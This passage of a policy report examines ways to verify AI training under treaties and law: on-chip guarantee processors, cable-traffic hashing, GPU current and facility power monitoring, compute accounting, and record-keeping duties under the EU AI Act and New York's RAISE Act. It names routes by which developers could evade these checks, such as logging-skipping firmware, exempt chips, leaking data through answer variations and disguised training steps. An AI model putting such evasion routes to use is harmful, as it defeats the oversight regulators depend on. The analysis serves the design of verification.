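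*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious device, an extra processor beside or inside the AI chip that monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. The processor could, for instance, count the operations in a training run and report only whether the total stayed under a limit, so inspectors would not need to see a transcript. The rules can change later if enough of the agreed parties approve.

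Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to prove what a chip did in the past. For a promise about the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when someone attacks it, because a government could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chip.

They estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier training, counting from when a manufacturer commits to the work. Design would take one to four of those years, and the rest would pass while older chips became obsolete. They wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the built-in version could not have met that date even if work had started the day they published. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily.

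### Objections and replies

Chips in a large training run work in step, so when one stops to take a snapshot, the rest may have to wait. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 100,000 chips would stop 10,000 times a day, or every 8.6 seconds. If each stop lasted a third of a second, the developer would lose about 4% of its training time.

The inspectors can rely on fewer snapshots if they make more visits. At 0.01 snapshots a day, the loss falls to 0.4%, and inspections for the Grok-sized run by a developer with 200,000 chips rise from 29 a year to 111. The extra inspections seem well worth it. The developer must also store the transcripts and pay for reruns. Shavit considers a 1% overhead much easier to accept than 20%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might ordinarily tolerate 1–2%, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if political leaders strongly backed the scheme.

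**Confidentiality.** A training transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, cut off from the outside world, that both sides trust. The developer loads its data there, the cluster checks the data against the digests and reruns the chosen segments, and the inspectors learn only whether the transcript passed. Building a cluster that rival governments would both trust is difficult. Scher and Thiergart say that in some possible futures this information could be comparable in secrecy to the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest that lower-tech precautions, such as on-site staff with limited outside contact, could partly make up for hardware that neither side fully trusts.

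**Reliance on chipmakers.** Chipmakers write and sign the firmware, so a chipmaker could secretly help a developer by supplying a version that skips the logging. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the root of trust, so that outsiders can look for backdoors, and expects physical inspections to reveal most tampering. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

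Another weakness of Shavit's scheme is that the same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from these jobs. Until somebody solves this, some chips would need an exemption, and a developer could try to train on those.

### Evidence from cables and power meters

Inspectors could avoid relying on the chipmaker by measuring from outside the chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and gives the inspectors only the digests. Optical splitters let the developer see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that belongs to the other.

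The inspectors can later choose digests at random and ask for the data behind them, which goes to a secure facility for replay. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it doesn't stop the training itself. A developer could still hide data in the small random variations of the answers it sends to customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak a terabyte this way in under three days. Nobody has built the device yet.

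Inspectors could also check a developer's declared workloads by measuring the current its GPUs draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of GPU current. After learning what declared work looked like, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 separately monitored GPUs each behaved like that, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor can also fail silently if the developer trains a model during the initial recording, because it then learns to treat training as normal.

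Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the power use of a whole facility. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Varying the amount of work in each step enormously was the only one of eight ways to hide training that worked. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

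These measurements could support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The developer lists what its chips did, inspectors verify as much as they can, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This accounting is inexact because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could claim repeated work that it never did and use the chip time for something else.

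### What the law asks developers to keep

No treaty of this kind exists yet, so the relevant duties are in domestic law and the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to record events automatically while they operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep these logs for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

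The documentation has to identify the system's version, explain how it relates to earlier versions, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is the closest the Act comes to a signed snapshot, but a manager's signature doesn't tie a report to a particular set of weights. The Act's record-keeping rules don't require the provider to keep old weights, sign models cryptographically or hold keys in hardware. A refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so most of these duties would not apply to the retailer.

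Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which are also met with written descriptions. They must document the model's design, training process and data, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

New York's RAISE Act covers the developers of the largest models. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 required them to keep their safety protocols, with the date of every revision, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. They had to keep their test results for the same period, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. The bill had no provisions on retaining weights, signing snapshots or using hardware keys. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so developers' exact duties depend on the amended text.

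A rule like that one has a gap, because an outsider who knows the procedure can run the same tests but needs the original weights to check whether the developer reported the results honestly.

Illinois SB 315 concerns audits, but a duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself preserve evidence. Unless the law or the auditor also requires the developer to keep the relevant weights, the developer may delete them before anyone asks for them.

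### What a signed chain would add to an audit

Suppose the retailer's assistant did count as high-risk, and in 2028 a regulator began investigating the April refunds. The retailer could lawfully have deleted its logs in late 2026. It would still have a document describing S3 and a test report with a manager's signature. The regulator could not tell whether the retailer had tested the weights that customers used, or whether someone had rewritten the description after the refunds came to light.

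With the signed chain, the test report could include the digest of the weights tested, and the regulator could compare that digest with S3's manifest. A timestamp from outside the company would show that the report existed before the trouble started. The links between records would let the regulator check the "relation to previous versions".

The law can help make the records complete in a way that cryptography can't. If it required a company to record every version it serves, serving an unrecorded version would be an offence, and the regulator would not have to prove that it did harm. Someone would still have to find the unrecorded version. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim, and these need no new hardware. An engineer who knows about an unrecorded model can report it even if no chip or power meter detected it.

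A regulator could start small by requiring every test report to include a digest of the tested weights with an outside timestamp. This would add 32 bytes and a short token to each report. The developer would also have to keep the weights for as long as the report. Storing each released version for ten years would be the main expense, but a version of a model the size of the retailer's takes up 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.
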